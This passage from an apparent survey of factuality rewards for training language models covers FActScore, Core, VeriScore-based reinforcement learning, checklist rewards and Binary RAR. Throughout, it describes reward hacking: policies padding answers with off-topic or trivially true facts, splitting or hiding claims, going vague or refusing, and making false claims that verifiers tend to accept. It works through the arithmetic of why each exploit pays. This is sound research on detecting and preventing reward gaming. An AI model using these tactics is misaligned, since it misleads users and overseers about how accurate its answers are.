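FActScore's list contains repetition that isn't in the passage. It has separate claims that the foundation supports children's education, that it supports sports programs, and that it supports both in Argentina. The third claim implies the first two, so Core would have duplicates to remove even from an answer that wasn't written to inflate the score.

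A policy could exploit uneven splitting by changing how it structures sentences. If the ten-claim answer puts its four unsupported details in a single phrase that the decomposer doesn't split, they count as one unsupported claim, and precision rises from 6/10 to 6/7.

The best claim size depends on the verifier. Lu and colleagues varied the number of facts per claim and measured a verifier's confidence, the gap between its probabilities for "true" and "false". With retrieved evidence, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was most confident about claims with one fact, while a smaller model trained on FActScore data was most confident about claims with four. They therefore used reinforcement learning to train a small network that decides whether to split each claim in two. Its reward is the change in the verifier's confidence after the split.

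Their method raised the verifier's confidence by an average of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy rose by 0.12 for claims from PerplexityAI's biographies. For claims from ChatGPT's biographies, the researchers report higher confidence with a negligible gain in accuracy, though some results were worse. On ChatGPT claims containing four facts each, checked against retrieved evidence, the trained splitter produced the highest confidence of the five methods but the lowest accuracy, 0.652 against 0.809 to 0.887 for the others. This is reward hacking in the checking pipeline, because the splitter learned to produce claims that made the verifier more confident but less often correct.

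### What still passes Core

If the entailment model links every pair, the ten paraphrases in the worked example collapse into the original claim and precision returns to 0.60. The eleven versions form 55 pairs, so if the model misses each link independently with a probability of 5%, the chance of at least one miss is 94%. One missed link is enough for a second copy to be counted, but this raises precision only to 7/11, or 0.64. A third copy is counted only if the model misses all three links among three versions, which would happen in about 2% of answers.

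Systematic gaps matter more than random errors. The repetitive training texts include statements that a person is an Indian citizen, is of Indian descent and has a homeland in India. None of these strictly implies the others, so even a perfect entailment model would not link them. A policy could replace exact paraphrases with closely related facts that have slightly different truth conditions, and most would be kept.

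Jiang and colleagues found that three different entailment models gave almost identical Core scores, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. But they measured this on Mistral's ordinary biographies, which contain few paraphrases, so the result is weak evidence about text written to evade the filter. They acknowledge that Core depends on the quality of these models and cannot stop every kind of manipulation.

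Mild truisms are a larger gap in Core. "She attended school" doesn't follow from any of the nine bleached claims. If it is true of 90% of people, its weight is 0.11 minus ε, which is positive when ε is 0.05, so Core keeps it. Once selected, it counts as much as the claim about the Apollo mission. Ten such statements would again raise the ten-claim answer from 0.60 to 0.80. Using the weights in the final score as well would prevent most of this increase. If the original claims had a weight of 5 each and the ten truisms 0.05 each, weighted precision would be 30.5/50.5, or 0.604.

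Surprise also differs from importance. A subject's middle name may be less predictable than their profession, but few readers need it. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) tracked FActScore as answers with false key information grew longer. The scores started low and rose as claims were added, which can happen even when there is no repetition for Core to remove. *Beyond Precision* (2026) weights facts by importance, though it does so when measuring recall. Off-topic facts can also be surprising, and they pass unless the user turns on Core's optional relevance check. Amatya and colleagues found that a later training reward credits off-topic facts like any other supported claim.

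Core can also discourage useful detail. Collins was born in Rome in 1930. If an answer gives the year as 1931, the decomposer may extract both "born in Rome" and "born in Rome in 1931". Core keeps only the more specific claim, which is false, so the answer loses credit for the correct city. A policy trained on this score would score higher by leaving out any year it was unsure of.

### Filters against repetition inside training rewards

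No published training run appears to use Core itself in a factuality reward. One reason may be the computation it requires, since a GPT-4 biography with 58 claims needs 3,306 directed comparisons, although Jiang and colleagues report minimal overhead in evaluation. The reward Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 has no explicit penalty for repetition.

Parts of the idea appear in training. Lu and colleagues use Core's measure of surprise as an input to their splitter, to indicate how much information each split loses, but don't include it in the reward. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) trains a decomposer partly on a checklist that covers whether each claim is verifiable, specific and faithful to its source. The checklist reward is the geometric mean of the claims' scores, which creates the same incentive to repeat claims unless another part of the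 reward prevents it. For example, two claims scoring 1.0 and 0.5 give a checklist reward of 0.71, and duplicating the better one raises it to 0.79.

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) penalizes repeated sentences in a model's reasoning. One version of the penalty counted every earlier sentence above a similarity threshold, which punished long texts too heavily and could make the reward fluctuate. The final version counts only sentences the model has actually repeated.

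The closest relative of Core in a factuality reward comes from the Baichuan-M3 Team (2026), in *Baichuan-M3*, a report on a medical language model. The team describes the same exploit, in which a policy adds many correct but low-value statements to dilute its errors. Their reward groups claims whose numerical representations are similar and keeps one representative from each group. It then computes

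R_fact = −(total weight of refuted or uncertain claims)/(total weight of all claims)

With equal weights, the ten-claim answer has a penalty of 0.40. Adding ten paraphrases would halve the penalty to 0.20 if they went uncaught, but grouping them with the claims they repeat keeps it at 0.40. In medicine, grouping claims by similarity is riskier than grouping them by entailment, because two claims may differ only in a dose. The team acknowledges this problem for a cache that reuses verdicts on similar claims, and the grouping step could make the same mistake.

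*Baichuan-M3*'s weights are also less useful against truisms than Core's. Each weight is the claim's highest similarity to any sentence in the answer. A truism that stands alone as a sentence, such as "Patients have symptoms", matches that sentence almost exactly and gets a weight near 1, while a claim extracted from a long clinical explanation, such as the diagnosis, may get less.

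## 2025: reinforcement learning on claim scores and true but off-topic padding

Jiang and colleagues had to give their models examples of padding, but in August 2025 Chen and colleagues reported that a policy trained on claim scores began to pad its answers without any examples. They describe their method as the first for online reinforcement learning on long-form factuality, and later published the work at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference.

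### From stored answers to fresh ones

Earlier methods used claim scores to rank answers before training began. According to Amatya and colleagues, FLAME, a 2024 method by Sheng-Chieh Lin and colleagues, ranks a model's answers to factual questions by S/T. It then trains the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. The pairs stay the same throughout training, even as the model changes.

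Chen and colleagues built a version of this for comparison. They sampled ten answers per question and chose the pair with the largest gap in precision, provided the gap exceeded 0.1 and the lengths differed by no more than about 10%. Without the length condition, the preferred answer would usually be the shorter one, and the model would learn to be brief. A developer can filter stored pairs this way, and the policy can learn only from the differences they contain.

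Online reinforcement learning removes that limit because the policy writes new answers throughout training. If an answer drifts into safe general facts and scores well, later groups contain more answers like it, and some drift further. The reward can therefore reinforce habits that were rare or absent at the start.

Chen and colleagues scored fresh answers with their faster version of VeriScore, in which eight copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, spread over 32 processors, extract and verify claims. For the final evaluation they used the original VeriScore with its own fine-tuned models, which gives some assurance that the policy had not merely learned the quirks of one verifier. This does not rule out padding, because neither version checks relevance.

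### A reward in three parts

The full reward, in the notation used here, is

R = S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μW

An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead. The first term is smoothed precision. The second rewards detail, with each further supported claim adding less than the one before. The third rewards relevance, where W is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count.

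Chen and colleagues added the detail term to discourage very short answers, but neither it nor the precision term measures relevance. A model that answered every question with the same accurate Wikipedia article would score well on both.

Something close to this happened in their early experiments. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the policy replied that Wildes is an immigration attorney, said that details of Wildes's work were not readily available, and offered information on immigration law instead. It then gave a long series of correct facts about that subject. The answer had high precision and plenty of detail but told the reader almost nothing about Wildes.

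The relevance judge is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that training started from. It writes its own answer to the question, then decides whether that answer or the policy's is better. It is prompted to ignore length and not to check facts, and the first term measures accuracy instead.

### Higher claim scores, worse answers

Chen and colleagues generated 7,000 factual questions with another model. They fine-tuned Llama on 3,000 of them, using the most precise of ten sampled answers as the target for each question, and used the rest for reinforcement learning. They then varied the reward weights and tested each model on six benchmarks. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of the starting model, so a win rate below 50% means GPT-4o preferred the starting model overall.

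| Reward | λ | μ | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
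| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

The precision reward increased supported claims by more than a quarter and cut unsupported ones by more than half, but the win rate dropped to 43.5%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to facts that were less relevant to the question.

Adding the detail term made the pattern clearer. Precision rose even though the new term rewarded saying more. The average answer gained 8.3 supported claims and only 0.4 unsupported ones, so about 95% of the net increase was supported, compared with three quarters of the claims under the precision reward. A model can reach 95% without knowing any more than before if it chooses easier things to say. Chen and colleagues found that the answers contained general, correct statements that were less relevant to the question. The win rate fell to 36.9%.

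The relevance term reversed the decline but lowered precision by 1.6 points. The researchers chose this setting, with no detail term, for their main model. A small detail weight of 0.01 added about four supported claims and kept the win rate above 50%. At 0.1, the win rate fell to 45.7%, which they interpreted as the return of reward hacking. Compared with the main model, these answers had 15.2 more supported claims and 6.2 more unsupported ones, so only 71% of the increase was supported. This suggests a somewhat different fault from the earlier one, because the policy seems to have written longer answers of about the same accuracy, not just added safe facts.

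Win rate measures padding only indirectly, since nobody counted the off-topic claims. The relevance term removed only one supported claim from the average answer but raised the win rate by almost 11 points, so the policy must have changed which claims it made or how it presented them. The term also trains the policy to win comparisons against the starting model, and the evaluation is another such comparison with a different judge, so some of the improvement may come from a style that judges like. Chen and colleagues give no error ranges, so the difference between 54.4% and 51.8% may be due to chance.

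The main model also looks less convincing on one benchmark than it does on average. On the hard questions of FACTORY, a test set with human-checked prompts, its supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2 per answer and its precision from 22.2% to 54.8%, but its win rate was only 47.1%. On LongFact, supported claims barely changed and the win rate was 65.2%. Training may have led the model to include facts that the starting model had learned but left out of its answers. But an 8-billion-parameter model probably hadn't learned that many additional relevant facts about the hardest questions, so some of the increase is probably padding.

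One published pair of answers shows both a real improvement and mild padding. Asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the starting model claimed, among other things, that the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine had worked there as a psychiatrist. The trained model avoided such fabrications, but it gave the hospital's street address and founding year twice each and noted that Bellevue, like many healthcare facilities, had responded to COVID-19.

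### Why off-topic claims pay

The threshold for adding a claim under smoothed precision, q > S/(T + 1), does not depend on the claim's relevance. If the policy knows little about Leon Wildes, most of its specific claims about him have a low q, while textbook facts about immigration law have a q close to 1.

Suppose the ten-claim answer with six supported claims gains twenty supported facts about immigration law. Precision rises from 0.60 (6/10) to 0.87 (26/30), and smoothed precision rises from 0.545 to 0.839. With natural logarithms, the detail term rises by 0.0135 if λ is 0.01, or by 0.135 if λ is 0.1.

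The relevance term can reduce the reward for padding by at most 0.1. If the ten-claim answer wins its comparison and the padded one loses, four off-topic claims are enough to make up the difference under the main model's weights, since 10/15 is larger than 6/11 + 0.1. A more accurate answer gains less from padding. With 27 of 30 claims supported, it would need 107 off-topic claims to offset the lost 0.1. That number falls to 67 with a detail weight of 0.01 and to 19 with a detail weight of 0.1, which helps explain why the relevance term stopped working when Chen and colleagues raised the detail weight.

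The detail term also lowers the bar for doubtful claims. With it, an added claim pays when

q > [S/(T + 1)] / [1 + λ(T + 2) log((S + 2)/(S + 1))]

For an answer with 29 of 40 claims supported, roughly the main model's average, the threshold is 71% without the detail term and 62% with λ at 0.1. The lower threshold fits the larger number of unsupported claims in the last row of the table.

### What a judge of whole answers can miss

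The judge returns one verdict on the whole answer, so a filler claim costs reward only when it changes that verdict. Write r for the answer's current smoothed precision. One more supported claim raises it by (1 − r)/(T + 2). If the claim also lowers the chance of winning the comparison by d, adding it pays when

μd < (1 − r)/(T + 2)

With μ at 0.1, the ten-claim answer gains from an off-topic claim unless the claim lowers its chance of winning by 38 percentage points. For the answer with 29 of 40 claims supported, the threshold is 7 points. One general sentence at the end of a good, long answer probably lowers the chance of winning by less than that. Several in a row may lower it by more, so the term should work better against answers like the one about Wildes than against a few stray sentences.

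The judge term also does little to deter padding when the policy knows too little to beat the reference answer, because W stays at 0 however much the policy pads. The judge also can't reward an answer for being accurate when it admits ignorance. It is instructed not to verify anything and compares the policy's answer with one it has just written itself, so a short, honest answer may lose to a confidently invented one. In a smaller rerun of the method, Amatya and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the judge term.

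Checking each claim for relevance, as SAFE does, would catch off-topic claims, but SAFE's check also discarded claims that belonged in the answer. Another approach is to decide what an answer should contain before the policy writes it.

### Scoring against a fixed checklist

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) prepares a checklist of facts for each training question. The base model, before any fine-tuning, answers each question, and an extractor splits the answers into claims. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model checks every claim against a July 2025 copy of Wikipedia. A final prompt then removes duplicates and anything not essential to the question from the supported claims. For the 14-billion-parameter model in the main experiments, this reduced an average of 38 supported claims per question to a checklist of 11.

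During training, a smaller verifier compares the policy's answer with the list and marks each item consistent, contradictory or missing. Two scores follow:

checklist recall = consistent items / all items

checklist precision = consistent items / (consistent + contradictory items)

Suppose the list holds ten facts about Wildes, and an answer states five correctly, contradicts one and omits four. Its recall is 0.50 and its precision is 0.83. Adding twenty correct claims about immigration law changes neither score, because they match nothing on the list. Repeating a fact in different words doesn't raise the scores either, since each item counts only once. Truisms don't help unless the filter left one on the list.

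The checklist does not cover false claims about other matters, so Li and colleagues add a truthfulness score. A model fine-tuned from the same base model estimates the probability that each claim in the answer is true, without looking at any evidence, and the score is the average. The best balance they found was

R_fact = ¼ × checklist recall + ¼ × checklist precision + ½ × truthfulness

Averaging the claim scores means padding can raise the reward again. If an answer's ten original claims average 0.60 and twenty easy ones scoring 0.98 each are added, truthfulness rises to 0.85 and R_fact rises by about 0.13. The main limit is a length penalty, which starts at 850 tokens (words or pieces of words) and grows to −1 at 2,048. The padded answer could run about 150 tokens past 850 before the penalty canceled the gain. A small bonus from a general model of human preferences might also discourage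 filler.

Li and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter model with each part alone and with both together. The table gives its FActScore on biographies and three measures on LongFact, all in percent. Recall is the number of supported claims as a share of a target of 64, and the win rate is against the base model.

| Reward | FActScore | Precision | Recall | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 46.8 | 68.5 | 61.4 | – |
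| Checklist only | 48.8 | 67.2 | 72.9 | 95.0 |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6 | 79.3 | 63.3 | 36.8 |
| Both, best balance | 61.2 | 70.4 | 77.6 | 94.6 |

Trained on the checklist alone, the policy covered more but was hardly more accurate, and its precision on FACTORY fell. Trained on truthfulness alone, it was much more accurate but lost most comparisons, as Chen and colleagues' policy did without a relevance term. The cause may be different here, because recall on another benchmark, LongWiki, fell from 66% to 37%, which suggests that the answers left out too much.

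Training on the combined reward also gave higher recall and a higher win rate than training on FActScore, with the same precision. Starting from a version of the model already fine-tuned to reason, both rewards gave a LongFact precision of 78%. Recall was 67% with the combined reward and 41% with FActScore, and the win rates against the starting model were 79% and 30%. The combined reward also takes less time to compute during training because it needs no searches. It took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 for FActScore, though it first required about 20 hours of preparation.

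None of these figures is direct evidence that the checklist reduced off-topic padding. Recall in the evaluation counts any supported claim, relevant or not, and the judge may have preferred longer answers. When training began from the base model, responses grew from around 100 tokens to around 700. In one published example, about the lawyer Amal Clooney, the trained model's answer has new sections saying that she often speaks at conferences, works with charities and collaborates with international legal bodies. These statements are on topic, but they are hard to get wrong and would fit many prominent lawyers.

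Checklist recall also gives no credit for a good fact that is missing from the fixed list. The list includes a fact only if the base model produced it, Wikipedia supports it and the filter marked it as essential. If the policy includes one of Wildes's important cases that the base model never produced, checklist recall stays the same, and the claim can help only by raising the truthfulness average. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their lists are not exhaustive. They tried applying the truthfulness score only to claims outside the list, because Wikipedia had already confirmed the others, and results were slightly worse on most measures. They attribute this partly to gaps in the lists, which sent valid claims to the less reliable of the two checks.

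## Late 2025: rewarding any answer that the evidence does not contradict

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tried to limit padding with a relevance term, but their reward still gave credit for each supported claim. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards the answer as a whole. Its Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR) is 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved passages, and 0 otherwise, so a claim that the passages neither support nor contradict is not penalized.

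### One verdict for the whole answer

The training prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to pick out examples with checkable facts and stored up to ten web pages for each prompt. During training, a keyword search finds the eight passages in those pages that best match the policy's answer, each up to 512 tokens long. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model then reads the question, the answer and the passages and looks for contradictions.

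Because this pipeline has no decomposition step, the policy can't gain from how an extractor splits sentences or which text it skips. The pipeline also checks each answer in one pass, so it processes two to four times as many answers as VeriScore in the same time.

The paper's description of the rule is stricter than the verifier's instructions. According to the abstract, an answer earns 1 only when it is "entirely factually correct". But the verifier's instructions give 1 even to an answer containing information that is not in the passages, as long as the passages don't contradict it. Under these instructions, omissions don't count as errors either.

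### Why padding stops paying

Suppose the verifier finds a contradiction in claim i with probability cᵢ, independently of the other claims. The expected reward is

E[R] = (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)…(1 − c_T)

Adding a claim multiplies this by 1 − c, which is never more than 1. If one of the ten-claim answer's unsupported claims contradicts a passage, the answer earns 0, and it still earns 0 after the policy adds twenty correct facts about immigration law. Adding paraphrases or truisms doesn't help either. The main argument for the method is that, without partial credit, the policy gains nothing by diluting its errors.

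The same formula favors leaving claims out, because even a true, well-documented claim adds nothing to the reward and carries a small risk of being wrongly rejected. If each claim has a 3% chance of a detected contradiction, an answer with thirty claims has an expected reward of 0.40, one with fourteen has 0.65 and one with five has 0.86. Vague wording also helps, because a passage can rarely contradict it.

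What keeps the policy from saying almost nothing is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training maximizes

E[R] − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The exact solution gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(R/β). All passing answers have the same R, so if the starting model was twice as likely to write one passing answer as another, the trained model is too. The version of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* presented at ICML 2026 reports a theoretical result of this kind, in which answers with errors become less likely and the distribution of error-free answers stays the same.

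Answer length can still change under that result. Suppose the starting model writes long answers 90% of the time and short ones 10% of the time, and that 5% of the long answers and 60% of the short ones pass. Short answers then make up 57% of the passing ones (0.060 out of 0.105), so training can make most answers short even though the reward has no length term.

A binary reward also gives the policy less to learn from on hard prompts. The researchers sample eight answers per prompt, and if all eight fail, none has an advantage over the others. When each answer has a 5% chance of passing, all eight fail about two thirds of the time.

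### Results against a VeriScore reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained two Qwen3 reasoning models with Binary RAR and with several alternatives, including a reward based on VeriScore and a general quality rating from a language model. In the table, long-form hallucination is the share of claims that retrieved text does not support, averaged over biographies and questions about other real-world entities. Short-form hallucination is the share of wrong answers on two question sets, PopQA and GPQA, when the model is allowed to say "I don't know". AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's responses when it is given general instructions, corrected for length. All columns show percentages except the last, which shows an average over ten benchmarks of general ability.

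| Model and training | Long-form hallucination | Short-form hallucination | AlpacaEval | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, starting model | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| DPO on stored pairs | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Quality rating | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, starting model | 66.2 | 68.7 | 41.7 | 58.7 |
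| VeriScore | 46.9 | 62.2 | 38.4 | 57.5 |
| Binary RAR | 37.7 | 41.9 | 43.0 | 58.2 |

On the larger model, Binary RAR and VeriScore reduced long-form hallucination by similar amounts. Nearly all of the difference came from biographies, where the hallucination rate was 45.8% with Binary RAR and 51.7% with VeriScore. The two rewards differed more in their effect on answer quality, as the VeriScore model lost 12.5 points on AlpacaEval and the Binary RAR model lost 0.8. On the smaller model, Binary RAR had a clear lead on hallucination, while VeriScore lowered the AlpacaEval score by only 3.3 points.

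The VeriScore-trained model padded its answers in the way Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had seen. It added correct but irrelevant information and replaced informative details with trivially true general statements.

The comparison may understate how well VeriScore can perform. The paper describes this baseline without the relevance term that had reversed the drop in Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' win rates. The researchers also stopped VeriScore training at 1,000 steps to limit the damage to general ability, while Binary RAR typically ran for 2,000. The extra steps may have helped Binary RAR reduce hallucination, although more VeriScore training would probably have lowered answer quality further.

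Claim counts are the best evidence that Binary RAR does more than shorten answers. In biographies by the 8-billion-parameter model, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6. Correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, while unsupported claims fell from 21.2 to 5.0. These counts do not show whether the remaining correct claims are as informative as the original ones. But on AlpacaEval, answers became shorter and the win rate without length correction barely changed, from 59.4% to 59.3%, which is some evidence that the model did not generally switch to safe statements.

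On short questions, the same model learned to refuse, declining to answer 55.2% of PopQA questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, but it gave slightly fewer correct answers overall. When the researchers required a guess on every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had not lost the underlying knowledge.

"I don't know" always gets a reward of 1, so under this reward alone a guess never scores higher than a refusal. The policy keeps answering only because the starting model usually answers and the penalty discourages large changes from that model.

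### What the altered rewards let the model exploit

Chen, Asai and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time. They report the results as plotted points and short descriptions of what the model did.

One variant kept VeriScore's separate claims but gave a reward of 1 to any answer that scored above 0.5. Training still degraded answer quality, which the researchers attribute to sensitivity to style. Padding could also have contributed. For example, if an answer has four supported claims out of ten, adding three supported filler claims raises its score from 0.4 to 7/13, or about 0.54, which is enough to pass.

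Another variant rewarded the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict. Its practical advantage is that when a search returns only irrelevant pages, every answer gets the same score and true claims are not penalized. The model exploited this reward by making correct but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell. Adding any uncontradicted claim raises the share if it is below 1, so this reward encourages filler just as precision does.

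In another test, the same verifier rated the whole answer's factuality from 0 to 10. This removed the extractor, but the model learned to write in styles that the verifier tended to rate highly.

The researchers conclude that the method works because it judges the answer as a whole and gives a binary reward. The ablations support the strict all-or-nothing rule more clearly than they support judging the whole answer at once. A closer test of whole-answer judging would split the answer into claims and give a reward of 1 only if the evidence contradicted none of them. Thresholding VeriScore at 0.5 is much more lenient toward errors, and it also counts claims as unsupported when the evidence doesn't settle them.

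Binary RAR failed when the penalty for drift was too weak. With the penalty's weight, β, at 0.001, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers that passed easily, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The paper does not specify which model this test used. The main experiments used 0.001 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.003 for the smaller one, so the right setting probably depends on the model.

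The exact solution can't explain this failure, because both settings put almost all the probability on passing answers. The difference must arise during training, when a weak penalty lets the policy drift toward the passing answers that are easiest to find. The theoretical result therefore offers limited protection in a real training run. The ICML summary of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* says that models "can't cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers", which is too strong because the paper's ablation produced such answers.

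### Details that no stored page mentions

Binary RAR can penalize a false claim only if a retrieved passage contradicts it, so the choice of pages matters. The researchers found the pages by searching Google with the answer already in the dataset, which an OpenAI model had written. Storing the pages in advance avoids slow web searches during training, but it ties the evidence to whatever the original answer discussed. If that answer covered a composer's symphonies and the policy writes about the composer's childhood, the stored pages may contain little relevant evidence.

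The researchers dropped prompts with fewer than three pages because so few pages often contain too little evidence for a reliable check. A rule that passes any answer the evidence does not contradict would reward almost every answer to a prompt with no useful pages, including a fabricated one. Dropping these prompts keeps such unreliable rewards out of training, but it also removes the obscure subjects on which a model is most likely to invent details.

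An error can also go unnoticed even when a stored page contradicts it. The search uses the whole answer to choose eight passages, whereas the VeriScore baseline retrieves up to four shorter passages for each claim. A wrong date in a long answer contributes only a few words to the search, so the passage with the right date may not be among the eight.

This rule does not penalize the policy for inventing a detail that no page mentions. A biography page will probably contradict a wrong birth year for the composer, but the passages are unlikely to contradict an invented childhood violin teacher, and the verifier is instructed to accept any statement they do not contradict.

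Chen, Asai and colleagues did not test whether training exploits this gap, so what follows is an inference from the rule. The incentive to invent claims is weaker than when the reward is the share of uncontradicted claims, because an answer that already earns 1 gains nothing from an invention. But the policy can still gain by replacing a risky claim with an invented one. If an answer's other claims are safe, replacing a birth year that has a 30% chance of being contradicted with an invented anecdote that has a 3% chance raises the answer's chance of passing from 70% to 97%.

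The results suggest that this did not happen on a large scale in the biographies. The evaluation counted unsupported claims as hallucinations even when no text contradicted them, and these fell by about three quarters. The likely reason is that the policy has no access to the stored pages and can't predict which invented details they will contradict, so it is safer to leave out doubtful details of every kind. The result is weaker evidence for subjects with few web pages, and the paper does not separate contradicted claims from unmentioned ones among the five unsupported claims that remained in the average biography.

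### Later comparisons

Failing every answer that contains an unsupported statement would close the gap, but it strengthens the incentive to say less. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, tested a reward of this kind, which gives 1 only if no sentence is unsupported or contradicted. They also tested a softer reward,

R = 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1W

where G is the all-or-nothing score, C measures coverage of a prepared list of key points, and W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the starting model. In the table, all figures are percentages except the number of claims, and DeepSeek-8B is a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

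| Model and reward | Fully supported answers | Key-point coverage | Claims per answer | Creative-writing win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, starting model | 21.4 | 45.9 | 16.0 | 20.8 |
| All-or-nothing | 41.2 | 33.4 | 11.7 | 10.8 |
| Softer combination | 27.3 | 49.9 | 24.9 | 29.2 |
| DeepSeek-8B, starting model | 20.6 | 36.4 | 19.4 | 4.6 |
| All-or-nothing | 51.2 | 16.3 | 8.6 | 1.6 |
| Softer combination | 38.2 | 46.1 | 17.8 | 5.8 |

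The all-or-nothing reward roughly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the answers covered fewer of the required points. The softer reward kept coverage high but improved support less. In early runs with the DeepSeek model, answer length dropped sharply within a few steps, and the training setup gives a fixed penalty to answers too short to judge. On biographies written from memory, almost no answer from any version was fully supported, so an all-or-nothing reward would have little to reinforce there.

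These results don't apply directly to Binary RAR, which accepts details that the evidence doesn't mention and used different training data. But they do show that the number of correct claims, which stayed steady in Chen, Asai and colleagues' biographies, doesn't stay steady under every all-or-nothing reward.

*Only Say What You Know* tested Binary RAR as a baseline for a competing method. It trained on questions from Reddit and measured F1@K on five benchmarks. Its VeriScore reward included terms for detail and relevance. The table gives the average scores.

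| Model | Starting model | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.60 | 59.93 | 59.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.63 | 65.16 | 65.76 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.49 | 69.15 | 68.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.51 | 67.95 | 68.10 |

Neither reward consistently outperforms the other, and neither clearly improved the two models used in the original study. The change of metric can't fully explain these results. If Binary RAR had again cut the average biography from 30.0 claims to 13.6 while keeping 8.6 correct ones, F1@20 would have risen from roughly 0.35 to 0.51. Qwen3-8B's biography score rose only from 39.90 to 40.05.

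The different prompts may explain the weaker result, or the baseline may have been tuned less than the method it was compared with. The large gain on Llama shows that Binary RAR can work in this setup, but the VeriScore reward did almost as well. Binary RAR was not among the five methods that Amatya and colleagues retested, so it still lacks an independent reproduction in its original setup.

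## 2024–2026: false claims that the verifier accepts

A policy can raise its reward by making false claims of a kind that the verifier tends to accept. This relies on incorrect verdicts, whereas padding and hidden claims can raise the reward even when every verdict is correct. From 2024 on, researchers measured several kinds of false claims that verifiers tend to accept, and in 2026 a team at Scale AI tracked how much undeserved credit a policy collected during training.

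### The probability that a claim passes

Let p be the probability that a claim is true. From here on, a stands for the false-accept rate among false claims and b for the false-reject rate among true ones. Adding the chance of a correct acceptance to that of a false one gives the probability of a favorable verdict:

q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, applies the same formula to whole answers. The factor 1 − a − b is the share of a difference in correctness that carries over to the reward. The survey cites a language model that checked answers to mathematics problems with a false-accept rate of 33.6% and a false-reject rate of 16.2%, for a factor of 0.50. A rule-based checker had no false accepts and a false-reject rate of 10.4%, so its factor was 0.90.

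If a and b were the same for every claim and added up to less than 1, claims more likely to be true would still earn more. The order can reverse when the rates differ between kinds of claim. A false claim of one kind is more likely to pass than a true claim of another when the first kind's false-accept rate plus the second kind's false-reject rate is more than 1.

Suppose a user asks about a village doctor who shares a name with a famous surgeon. The policy can add one of two claims to the ten-claim answer, whose smoothed precision is 0.545. The rates are invented.

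| Added claim | p | a | b | q | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor opened a clinic in 1924 (recorded only in a local archive) | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.362 | 0.530 |
| The doctor won a national medal (which the surgeon won) | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.805 | 0.567 |

The claim about the medal raises the expected reward even though it is almost certainly false, while the almost certainly true claim about the clinic lowers it. The human audit of VeriScore found that most of the errors were false rejects, but a low average false-accept rate gives little protection if the verifier readily accepts some kinds of false claim. The rate also depends on who writes the text. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers whose false-accept rate rose from 32% to 83% as the model writing the answers became stronger.

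### Evidence about the wrong person

In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) measured the problem shown in the medal example, using 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia (4.6 on average). They gave language models five retrieved passages per name and asked for a biography. Llama-13b-chat wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, combining a swimmer's birth year with an American football figure's death year. FActScore gives the biography 100% because Wikipedia supports each fact separately.

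Their corrected metric, D-FActScore, groups the facts that a reader would take to be about the same person, finds the Wikipedia page that best fits each group, and checks the whole group against that page alone. Human annotators applied both metrics to 100 biographies per model. The last column gives the score from an automatic version of D-FActScore.

| Model | FActScore (%) | D-FActScore (%) | Automatic D-FActScore (%) |
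|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 96.3 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 86.4 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9 | 83.2 | 88.5 |

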